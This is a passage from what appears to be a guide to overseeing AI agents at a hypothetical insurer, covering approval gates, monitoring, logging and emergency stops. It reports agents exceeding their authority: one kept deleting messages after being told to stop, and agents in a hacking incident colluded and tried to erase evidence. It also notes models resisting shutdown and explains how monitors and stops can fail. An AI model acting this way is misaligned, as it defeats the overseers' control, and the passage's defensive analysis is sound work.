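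The £5,000 limit alone would still allow a run of 1,200 payments to reach £6 million, more than three times the normal total, because the average invoice is only £1,500. The daily total reduces this to £2 million, slightly more than the £1.8 million the insurer normally pays. Even with the final check, a faulty matching agent could approve false invoices up to the daily total. The worst case for any one agent therefore falls from £10 million paid to anyone to £2 million paid to known suppliers. The insurer could probably recover much of that by deducting it from later invoices, unless a supplier was dishonest or had gone bankrupt.

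These limits take up staff time. If 3% of invoices exceed £5,000, someone has to handle 36 a day. At four minutes each, that takes nearly two and a half hours.

The three agents must also remain separate in practice. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions spread across several agents can combine in ways that a review of one agent at a time may miss. For example, if the reading agent could also create purchase orders, it could invent an order to match a false invoice. The other two agents would then approve and pay the invoice without breaking any rule. All three might also make the same mistake if they ran on the same model. The insurer could use ordinary software instead of a model for the simplest part of the matching, comparing two numbers.

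### Whether firms should use agents only for low-risk tasks

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of the six, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has a shorter version of the advice, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The centre recommends starting with small, tightly limited trials, and considers an agent unready for use if the firm cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does.

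Many users already give agents more than low-risk work. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 publicly available tools for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Published tool packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

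Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Least privilege is especially hard to apply to these tools, because one permission can cover almost anything a person could do on the same screen.

However, Stein's data can't show how many firms let agents do sensitive work, because a download doesn't prove anyone used the tool and the data exclude tools that firms build privately. About 90% of downloads were for packages used mainly in software development and IT. Few financial firms in the Bank of England and FCA survey had or planned agents with powers such as making payments. Firms therefore seem to ignore the advice more often for medium-risk tasks than for the most dangerous ones.

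The advice is also difficult to apply because the risk depends on the agent's permissions as well as its task. SaaStr's agent could delete live data while building a trial application, a task that sounds low-risk. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. They would not need to suggest this if they expected every firm to keep to low-risk tasks, so the advice makes more sense as a starting point than as a permanent ban on riskier tasks.

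The insurer could come close to following it by using agents to read and match invoices and ordinary software to pay them. A script would send an approved amount to a known account more predictably than a language model. An agent that makes payments is more useful for exceptions, such as a payment the bank has rejected, but those payments also most need a person to check them.

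## Human approval and monitoring

Permission limits prevent an agent from doing things it should never do, but they don't ensure that a permitted action is right in a particular case. For example, an agent may be allowed to resend payments that the bank has rejected, but resending a given payment could still be a mistake. The firm therefore has to decide which actions a person should check, and when.

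### Before, during or after the action

With approval before an action, the agent stops at an approval gate until a person decides. With supervision, the agent keeps working while someone watches and can interrupt it. With review afterwards, someone examines the finished work and corrects any mistakes.

People who work with coding agents already combine approval and monitoring. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 69% said they interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, and 52% said they checked the result afterward. Some developers also agree on a plan with the agent before it starts, so one decision covers many steps.

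An approval gate, like a permission limit, has to be software that the agent can't override. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Even a software gate can let actions through if it has a fault.

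### Which actions need which check

A firm can choose by asking whether it could undo the action, how much harm the action could do, and how fast the agent works. If the firm can undo the action cheaply and completely before anyone relies on it, review afterwards is usually enough. If it can't, the choice between supervision and approval depends on how much the agent could lose before someone stopped it:

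possible loss = loss per minute × minutes needed to notice and stop the agent

The hypothetical insurer's payment agent pays out £15,000 a minute. If a fault made every payment wrong and the insurer could bear a loss of at most £50,000, supervision would keep the loss within that limit only if someone could notice the fault and stop the agent within three minutes and 20 seconds. If a single action could lose more than £50,000, a person would need to approve it beforehand, because stopping the agent afterwards would be too late.

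A person needs time to check each action before approving it. If an insurer's agent made ten payments a minute, one person would have six seconds for each, but a proper check takes about four minutes. The insurer would have to slow the agent down, leave most of the checking to ordinary software, or accept that its approver would not check payments properly.

| Action by an agent | Can the insurer undo it? | Possible harm | Pace | Suitable check |
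|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register an emergency claim | Yes, by correcting the record | Small if wrong, serious if late | Urgent | Review the same day |
| Pay a matched invoice of up to £5,000 | Usually, by deducting it from later invoices | Small for each, large in total | Ten a minute | Supervision, with an automatic pause |
| Resend a payment the bank has rejected | Often not, if it reaches the wrong account | The whole payment | A few a day | Approval |
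| Refuse a claim | Only after the customer has suffered a delay | Serious for the customer | Dozens a day | Approval |
| Delete duplicate customer records | No | Loss of records the insurer needs | Thousands at once | Approval |

Requiring approval is sometimes the riskier choice. In the emergency claim, a customer with a flooded house would have to wait for the approver, while a wrongly registered claim would do little damage before the afternoon.

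The insurer can also change which kind of oversight an action needs by changing the action. If the agent moved duplicate records to a holding area for 30 days instead of erasing them, review afterwards would be enough. Holding each batch of payments for an hour before release would give a supervisor far more than three minutes.

An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes a similar distinction. He lets several coding agents run without asking him anything and checks on them when he needs to, but he goes back to approving each step when an agent reviews a colleague's code for him.

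### How often people say yes

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic and covers Claude Code, its coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. When the agent presented a whole plan instead, users rejected it 39% of the time.

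A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of them. A user who rejects a plan may also just want something changed. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic needed requests it knew were bad.

It therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

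Anthropic ran this study to support an automated check that it sells, and the testers had no stake in the code. A developer looking after a live database would probably do better. But 86% of the testers approved the command even though it was plainly dangerous, and the test conditions may not fully explain that.

People outside the software industry did better in Yan's experiment, though still not well. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Some of their approvals may have been sensible, since 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. It is harder to explain why 35% let it read the user's private messages. The session took about 11 minutes, so the experiment can't show how participants would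 behave after a month.

As users gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let it run without approvals, but they also interrupt it more often. In a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share passed 40% by a user's 750th session. Over the same span, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

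The two trends are compatible if experienced users are moving from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, gives a more mundane explanation for part of the change. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, and some users may have needed time to find the setting they preferred. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those who trusted the agent from the start.

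By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. In August, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for individual and small-team plans, and planned to do the same for large companies later. A firm that believes its staff approve each action should therefore look at its current settings.

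### Why approval decays

The most obvious cause is the number of approval requests. A participant in Salerno and colleagues' interviews said that approvals defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and file systems and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. They knew the risk but preferred it to answering hundreds of requests a session.

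A large volume of requests is even harder to review carefully when the requests are repetitive. Research on security warnings found long ago that people pay less attention to a message each time they see it. If 1% of the insurer's payments are wrong, an approver sees 99 correct ones for every mistake and gets used to approving them. A third of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey admitted becoming less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are.

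Many requests also omit information the approver needs. In 31 of the reports about file systems, the request showed the command but not its effect. For example, a developer might approve a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" and so authorise whatever code that file contains, which even a careful reading of the request wouldn't reveal.

The last cause is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output instead of checking it oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. Those participants missed problems that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

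Both errors could occur in the insurer's finance team. A clerk may approve an invoice labeled "matched" even though its purchase order shows a different amount, and a clerk who relies on the agent to flag problems may never look at the invoices it didn't flag. Some of this trust is reasonable if the agent is right 99% of the time, but a good record on routine invoices is weak evidence of how well it handles unusual ones. Human-factors researchers also warn of the opposite mistake, in which people stop using a machine that would have helped them.

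### What restores the check

The insurer should start by sending its approvers fewer, better-chosen payments. Suppose 12 of the day's 1,200 payments are wrong. A clerk who approves all 1,200 and catches 5% of the mistakes, as the tired testers did, stops fewer than one wrong payment a day. If software instead picks out the 60 most suspicious payments, including ten of the 12 wrong ones, a clerk who catches 60% of those ten, roughly the rate in Yan's experiment, stops six. At four minutes each, the 60 checks take four hours. These rates come from other tasks, so the insurer would have to measure its own, but the gap is wide enough that checking only the suspicious payments would still catch more mistakes even if the rates were far off.

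Cutting the number of requests isn't enough, though. For another group in Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the people who decided on all 18 actions.

A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, but when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer such actions than the people asked to approve each action separately. Yan assigned some of this group after the random allocation had ended, and the study doesn't establish why they were more lenient. But the results do show that "ask" is a weak rule for actions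 the firm never wants, so the insurer should forbid those outright.

Each approval request should show what the action will do and the evidence for it. For example, the payment agent's request to pay a plumbing firm £4,200 might show that the purchase order is for £2,400, the bank details changed three days ago, and the payment can't be recalled after 4 pm. The clerk should be able to open the original invoice, because the agent's summary may contain the mistake the clerk is looking for. The approval should cover only that amount and account. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees approved an action, but the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

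The insurer can check whether reviewers are paying attention by planting false invoices in the queue, as Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands and as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. Reviewers should know that some invoices are planted but not which ones, and the payment system has to block a planted invoice even if a reviewer approves it. The insurer will need many planted invoices. A reviewer who catches all 20 could still be missing up to about 14% of such errors, since someone with that miss rate would catch 20 in a row about one time in 20. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 catches in a row. The result also applies only to the kinds of error the insurer planted.

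Rotation limits how long one person reviews requests without a break. The fall from 17% to 5% suggests changing reviewers well before the fiftieth request, although Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores attention. Rotation also requires training several people, and not knowing the suppliers may impair a reviewer's judgment more than boredom would.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to refuse a request without being penalized. Salerno and colleagues found that time pressure affects how closely people check, and a clerk whose manager counts cleared invoices is always under time pressure. The insurer could judge reviewers by the planted errors they catch, and have the system hold any unanswered request. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't immediately propose a variation.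 Asking reviewers whether they feel in control would be a poor test, because participants reported high control under all three of Yan's designs, including the one that blocked least.

### What to log

Supervision and review both depend on a record of what the agent did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks an investigation of a misbehaving agent must establish facts including which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether different copies worked together. Investigators cannot reconstruct these facts afterwards unless the log contains them.

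For each action, the insurer's log should therefore record the time, the agent and which copy of it was running, the versions of the model and harness, and the person or agent that set the task. It should also record the exact request to the outside system, the result of the permission check and the reply. For an approved action, it should add who approved it, what the screen showed them and how long they took, so that an approver who takes two seconds over every invoice is easy to spot. The log should include messages between agents too, with one reference number for the whole job, so that an investigator can follow an invoice through all three agents that handled it.

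The agent's own account is useful but doesn't prove what happened. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63% of respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. The payment system's record is better evidence. The ban on agents altering logs also matters here, since Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that agents in that incident tried to hide or erase evidence of what they had done.

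### Using one AI system to watch another

No person can read everything 40 agents write to a log, so firms increasingly use a second AI system to check the agents' work. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks each action before it runs, except for read-only actions, such as opening a file, and edits inside the project's folder, which the user can reverse. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action it should block.

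The check uses a fast filter that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second stage that rechecks what was blocked. In tests described in Anthropic's article on the design, the filter alone wrongly stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

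In the later study with paid testers, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six (5%) of the 116 that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it caught. The same commands seem to have been hard for both people and software to catch, so having tired testers review what the check allowed added almost nothing. Anthropic nevertheless advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

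If an agent and its checker both come from Provider A, an outage there would stop both, and the insurer would have to make sure that no agent kept running unchecked. A single update could also change how both behave, and they may share blind spots. Moving the checker to Provider B would prevent the shared outage but only some of the shared mistakes, because different companies' models often make the same errors. It is still unknown how often a checker misses its own agent's mistakes.

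The insurer would do better to use ordinary software for simple comparisons, since it won't repeat a language model's misreadings. The AI checker can then focus on questions that require interpreting text, such as whether an email authorises a change.

### Agents that work together

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during internal tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and that the models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products have. In a later evaluation, OpenAI restored the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. An insurer's invoice agent is therefore very unlikely to break into another company's systems.

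The incident is still relevant to monitoring because OpenAI had intended most of these agents to work alone, but they found ways to exchange messages, then shared discoveries and divided up the work. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 went on to join the attack.

One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent wrote "GO" on their shared message board, and the first went ahead. The second agent's log would show only a two-letter note, and the first's would show what looked like permission, so a reviewer would have to read both together to see that one agent had authorised another to do something no person had approved.

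The insurer should compare its agents with one another, add up what they do as a group, and look for agents that exchange information even though their jobs are unrelated. It doesn't need to suspect collusion to make these checks, since the cause will more often be innocent. For example, a claims agent might leave a comment on a supplier's record, and a payment agent might treat it as an instruction.

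### Alerts and time to detection

People stop acting on alerts that are usually false. Suppose the insurer's 40 agents take 48,000 actions a day, 12 of them seriously wrong, and an AI checker performs as Anthropic's did in early tests. It would catch ten of the 12 errors and raise 192 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 20 would be real. If all 12 errors were among the 1,200 payments and the insurer checked only those, the checker would still catch ten errors but raise only about five false alarms. The insurer should therefore reserve alerts for the actions that matter and for a few clear signs of trouble.

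| Trigger | Example at the insurer | First response |
|---|---|---|
| An action no agent should attempt | Paying an unlisted account or deleting a log | Pause the agent |
| An unusual quantity | More than ten payments a minute | Pause the run |
| Repeated refusals | Three blocked requests in a row | Pass the job to a person |
| Unexpected contact | A payment agent acting on a claims agent's note | Pause both agents |
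| Silence | No log entries for two minutes during a run | Pause the run |

Claude Code uses the third trigger. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands over to the user, or shuts down if no user is there.

Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The insurer's payment agent can pay out £450,000 in that time. Suppliers can wait for their money, so software should pause the payment run first, and a person should then decide whether to restart it. The insurer can't simply pause emergency claims, so an alert there should send new claims to human staff.

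Time to detection runs from the first wrong action to when a responsible person recognises the problem. Suppose a fault starts at 9:00, an alert goes off at 9:12, and someone reads it at 9:20 and understands it at 9:25. The time to detection is 25 minutes, during which a fully faulty agent would pay out £375,000. An automatic pause at 9:12 would limit that to £180,000. By recording each interval separately, the insurer can see whether it needs better alerts or faster human responses.

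Firms can make their response to an incident look faster than it was by measuring it from the security alert. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, and by the next day its staff had connected the activity to Hugging Face. But one of its teams had noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than seven weeks earlier, and the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what that meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. OpenAI says its monitoring system, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI worked it out afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

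Random checks can find faults that never trigger an alert, such as the replacement model that wrongly pays 1% of invoices. If a clerk examines 60 of each day's 1,200 payments, the chance of including at least one of the 12 wrong ones is about 46% a day and 95% over five days. If the clerk recognises only 60% of the errors they look at, the five-day figure falls to about 84%. The insurer would probably find the fault within a week, after losing up to £90,000, rather than when someone reconciled the accounts.

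## Building an emergency stop that works

An alert limits a loss only if someone can stop the agent. An emergency stop, often called a kill switch, has to halt both the agent and its effects, and the effects are harder to halt. If the hypothetical insurer switches off its payment agent one second after the agent sends a transfer to the payment system, the money will probably still leave the account.

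The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for an emergency stop in interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes the advice that firms "should always be able to 'pull the plug'". The NCSC adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough, so a firm should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and interrupt its connection to the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it also recommends running the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, which would give the firm separate connections to cut. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

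### Six levels of stop

The insurer could stop its payment agent in six ways. The table lists them by how much of the business they usually interrupt, from least to most.

| Stop | What it halts | What it leaves running | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause new tasks | Work the agent has not started | The task under way | The agent's owner or deputy |
| Narrow permissions | Chosen actions, such as payments | Everything else the agent may do | The owner, through the control layer or the payment system |
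| Cancel the run | Further steps in one run | Tools already at work, and requests other systems have accepted | The employee who started the run, or the owner |
| Revoke credentials | New requests made with those keys | Accepted requests, and any other keys the agent has obtained | The security team |
| Cut network access | New connections from the agent's machines | Work already under way on outside systems | The security or network team |
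| Cut access to the model | Further planning by every agent on that connection | Actions the model has already requested | The security team, or the provider |

Pausing new tasks does little if a single task covers the whole daily run. If the insurer paused new tasks twenty minutes in, the agent would still pay the remaining 1,000 invoices, worth £1.5 million, because they belong to a task it had already started. If the insurer gave the agent invoices in batches of 50, a pause would take effect within five minutes.

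The insurer can narrow the agent's permissions so that it can still read invoices but can't make payments, which lets investigators see what it tries to do next. Revoking credentials is more thorough, but if several agents share a key, they all stop. Cutting the network helps when nobody is sure which keys the agent holds, but it can also cut off the agent's log unless the log travels by a separate route.

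Closing an agent's connection to the model prevents it from planning anything new, but the harness may still carry out the last action the model requested. If the insurer's eight critical workflows on Provider A share one connection, closing it to stop one agent would halt all eight. Giving each agent its own connection would avoid that.

A narrower stop can therefore be more reliable than a broader one. Blocking payments in the payment system stops the money directly, so the insurer should normally do that first, then use the broader stops if the agent could do harm in other ways.

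AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had to use several levels of stop on 28 July 2026, when it noticed unusual data transfers during a test of agents' hacking ability. It found that some agents had targeted real people and organisations. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that the institute ended the tests and quarantined the test environments, then later that day disabled access to the models for all users. AISI says it contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That may be quick for a research organisation that first had to work out what its agents had done, but the insurer's agent can pay out £900,000 in an hour. The insurer needs to decide the order of its stops before an emergency.

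Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the stop must not rely on the agent obeying an instruction to stop. Turner also reports the NCSC's warning that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in the technical controls around them. The stop should therefore act on the payment system, the service that issues keys or the network, and the agent should have no permission to change any of them.

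### Why actions can continue after a stop

Every action has a commit point, after which the agent's software can no longer withdraw it. An email reaches that point when the mail system accepts it for delivery. If the agent has already handed an action to another system when someone orders the stop, that action is in-flight, and stopping the agent may not stop it.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July, sets out four conditions for a stop that does what its name promises:

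- While the agent waits for approval, no action that the approval should control takes place.
- A rejected action never happens.
- When the agent resumes, nothing runs twice.
- After a cancellation or a timeout, no further action lands.

Khan applies all four at the commit point, so an agent may keep calculating after a cancellation as long as nothing more reaches the outside world.

To test the conditions, Khan built very small workflows in six open-source frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. The workflows used no language model because Khan was testing how each framework handles an existing plan. Each test action wrote a log entry, which showed whether the action happened before or after the decision.

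| Framework | Parallel action ran while approval was pending | Action ran twice on resumption | Action landed after cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js, its JavaScript version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes |
| CrewAI | Has no approval gate | No result | Yes |

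All five frameworks with approval gates let a parallel action run while another awaits approval. Suppose one branch of the insurer's agent asks a clerk for approval while another branch, in the same step, makes a payment. The framework suspends the first branch but lets the second finish, so the money has gone before the clerk can click "reject". The test did not apply to CrewAI, which asks for a person's comments only after a tool has run.

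Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate and one to three actions. All 577 actions on another branch but in the same step as the gate ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later steps ran during the pause, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch. The framework finished the gate's whole step before anyone could reply, so a faster reply would not have stopped the 577 actions.

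These results also suggest that developers can partly fix the problem by putting an approval gate directly before each sensitive action, on the same branch. The action will then wait for approval, as the finance team expects. It is dangerous to assume that one gate pauses the whole agent, but the documentation encourages this assumption. LangGraph's describes a pause in "graph execution", meaning the whole workflow, and Khan found no framework that warned that parallel actions would go ahead.

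The repeated actions, by contrast, happen because LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning. If the agent makes a payment and then asks for approval of something else in the same step, the payment goes out again when the clerk approves. LangGraph's documentation does explain this. The frameworks from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI avoided the problem by saving completed work.

Whether a cancellation worked depended on how the tool was built. In the Python frameworks where Khan tested both kinds of tool, a tool written so that the program could interrupt it stopped when cancelled. A tool running on a separate thread, a part of the program that works independently, completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation. The JavaScript version could not interrupt even the first kind. A finance manager at the same insurer could have two payment tools that looked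 identical on screen, only one of which would stop when cancelled.

Timeouts varied even more. OpenAI's framework does not allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer learns of the problem early. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished and taken effect.

### How likely this is in ordinary work

The parallel failure can occur only when an agent requests several actions at once, and on ordinary tasks the models Khan tested rarely did so in a harmful way. Khan ran GPT-4o and a Claude model through a standard set of retail and airline customer-service tasks. In 71 batches that contained an action needing approval, neither model paired that action with a harmless lookup, the combination Khan had looked for in earlier tests. GPT-4o combined two actions that change something in nine of its 52 batches, while Claude never did.

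But the task matters a great deal. When Khan chose jobs that needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are not unusual. In the same customer-service benchmark, the reference solutions to 60 of 165 tasks contain at least two actions that change something.

Khan also ran four models on three tasks that seemed likely to cause the failure, and an action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In those runs, Khan placed the approval on one branch and the action on another. The runs confirm that a live model can trigger the fault, but they don't measure how many firms have built their agents that way.

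Reports from users support some of the findings. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, including agents that restarted from the beginning after an approval and one that ran to completion after its user cancelled it. No report described an agent acting while a person was still deciding. This may be rare, or people may not have noticed it.

Khan is an independent researcher who worked alone and also built the repair the paper recommends. The counts from the random workflows are convincing because a framework given the same plan behaves the same way each time, and other developers can rerun the tests. The figures for models are less certain because GPT-4o is far behind the models firms now buy, and newer ones may request parallel actions more or less often.

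### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, a small program called SoundGate, sits between the agent and the systems it acts on. Before each action, the agent's tool sends the gate a request and goes ahead only if the gate releases it. For an invoice payment, the request would contain the number of the run, a key that identifies the payment, such as the invoice number, and a note of whether the payment needs approval. The gate then works through four checks:

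1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this payment in this run, it refuses the repeat.
3. If a person has rejected the payment, it refuses.
4. If the payment needs approval, it holds the payment until a person decides. Otherwise, it releases the payment.

The framework can still run several branches at once, but any action that needs approval waits at the gate, whichever branch it comes from. Work such as reading a database or drafting an email can continue in the meantime.

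With the gate in place, none of the failures Khan found in the six frameworks recurred, and no actions occurred during a pause in the 1,200 runs with live models. In 20 retail customer-service conversations, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes the agent submitted and typically added about a thousandth of a second to each. The sample is small, but so short a delay would clearly not hold up an agent that makes ten payments a minute.

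The gate controls only the actions that pass through it. Connecting a tool to it takes about 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool in a large company's software is much more work. If a developer forgets one, its actions bypass the gate and nobody notices. A network rule that lets tools connect only to the gate solves much of this problem, because a forgotten tool then fails the first time it tries to reach an outside system.

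The choice of key also matters. If the agent's software generates a new key for each attempt, the gate can't detect a repeated payment. If two instalments share an invoice number, the gate will refuse the second. The gate also checks for repeats only within a single run. If the insurer cancels a faulty run and starts a new one, the gate will treat every invoice as new, including those the agent has already paid, so the payment system still has to check its own record of completed payments.

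If the gate fails, the agent has to stop acting, which makes the gate another single point of failure. The gate can also have bugs. During development, random testing showed that an early version could release the same action twice, and a mathematical check of the design then found another fault. A firm that writes its own gate should expect similar errors.

An alternative is to run agents on sturdier software such as Temporal, which engineers often recommend. It records each completed piece of work so that a program can recover after a crash. In Khan's tests, Temporal prevented repeated actions, but a parallel action still went ahead while another branch waited for approval. Temporal's documentation contains no guarantee against this. A cancelled tool stopped only if it had been reporting back regularly, because Temporal delivers the cancellation in reply to those reports. The insurer would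 therefore need a gate even with Temporal.

### Proving that the work has stopped

Even a gate can't stop an action it has already let through. By the time someone orders a stop, the agent may have passed work to a queue, another company or a program with its own credentials.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, September 2026) shows how a stop can look complete when it isn't. In its example, a program called a worker carries out jobs for two separate sources of authority, such as two departments of a company. The first department's agent puts a message in the worker's queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The company then cancels the agent's task and receives confirmation, revokes its token and sees its process end. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the worker can still pick it up and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

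All three signs were accurate, but none of them covered a message already in the queue. The confirmation meant one system had accepted the request to cancel, the end of the process meant one program had stopped, and the revocation meant the issuer no longer accepted that token.

Shutting down the worker would prevent the transaction but also stop the second department's legitimate work. Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing only the first department's authority. Every system that could complete an action then sets up a barrier and refuses anything that still depends on that authority. The company also has to account for every message between systems. Otherwise, one system could report an empty outbox just before sending a message, and the next could report an empty inbox just before receiving it.

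The procedure ends in one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that no work under the withdrawn authority can still take effect, and that the company has accounted for everything that got through before the barriers went up.
- *Not quiescent* means that the company has found work that could still take effect.
- *Indeterminate* means that it can't tell, perhaps because a supplier has not replied.

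Suppose the payment agent's log shows 150 requests. The payment system has sent 130 of them to the bank and withdrawn 15, but it has no record of the other five. The verdict is indeterminate, and the insurer can't change that by waiting, because Zhu and Wang never count a timeout as success. Even a quiescent verdict would not reverse the 130 payments.

Zhu and Wang tested their design on 17 scripted cases. A late action still went through in the three that relied only on cancelling the task or withdrawing the authority, but not in the four they describe as having barriers or testing a restart or an out-of-date process. No outside provider took part, so the tests support the design's logic but don't show whether banks and cloud companies would supply the evidence it needs. If a supplier can't report what it has accepted or refuse it later, the company can't reach a quiescent verdict for work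 it has sent to that supplier.

The insurer can use the idea without adopting the whole procedure. It needs a list of every system to which the payment agent can send work, and a way to check what work each one has accepted but not finished. Before connecting an agent to a supplier's system, the insurer should find out whether the supplier can provide that information.

### What each minute costs

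The earlier formula for possible loss is more useful here with the time to notice and stop an agent split into three stages:

exposure = actions per minute × average value × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to take effect)

If the insurer takes ten minutes to detect a fault, three to decide what to do and two to make the stop take effect, the agent keeps making payments for 15 minutes. At ten payments a minute and £1,500 each, it makes 150 payments worth £225,000. The loss would reach that amount only if every payment were wrong. If the fault affected 1% of payments, the agent would probably make one or two wrong ones.

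| Change to the insurer's arrangements | Payments sent | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | £225,000 |
| The stop takes effect at once | 130 | £195,000 |
| Software pauses the run without waiting for a decision | 120 | £180,000 |
| Detection takes five minutes instead of ten | 100 | £150,000 |
| A 30-minute hold, and the stop reaches the held payments | 0 | £0 |
| A 30-minute hold, but the stop reaches only the agent | 150 | £225,000 |

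A faster switch helps little, because most of the 15 minutes passes before anyone knows there is a fault. Better detection helps more, but some payments still go through. In a statement in early August, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

The hold works because the payment system keeps each payment for 30 minutes before sending it to the bank. The first wrong payment would leave at minute 30, and the stop takes effect at minute 15. Detection could therefore take as long as 25 minutes without any money leaving. With a ten-minute hold, five minutes' worth of payments, or £75,000, would leave before the stop took effect.

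The last row shows how a hold could fail to prevent any payments. If the insurer stops the agent but not the queue, the payment system will release all 150 payments on schedule, although the agent has been off for 15 minutes. The stop must freeze the held payments as well as the agent. Khan's gate does something similar for actions awaiting approval, since cancelling a run discards everything the gate holds for that run.

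Freezing the queue also delays good payments. If the fault began at least 15 minutes into the run, the queue would hold 300 payments when the stop took effect, half of them from before the fault. Suppliers can wait while staff separate the good payments from the bad.

### Who should hold the switch

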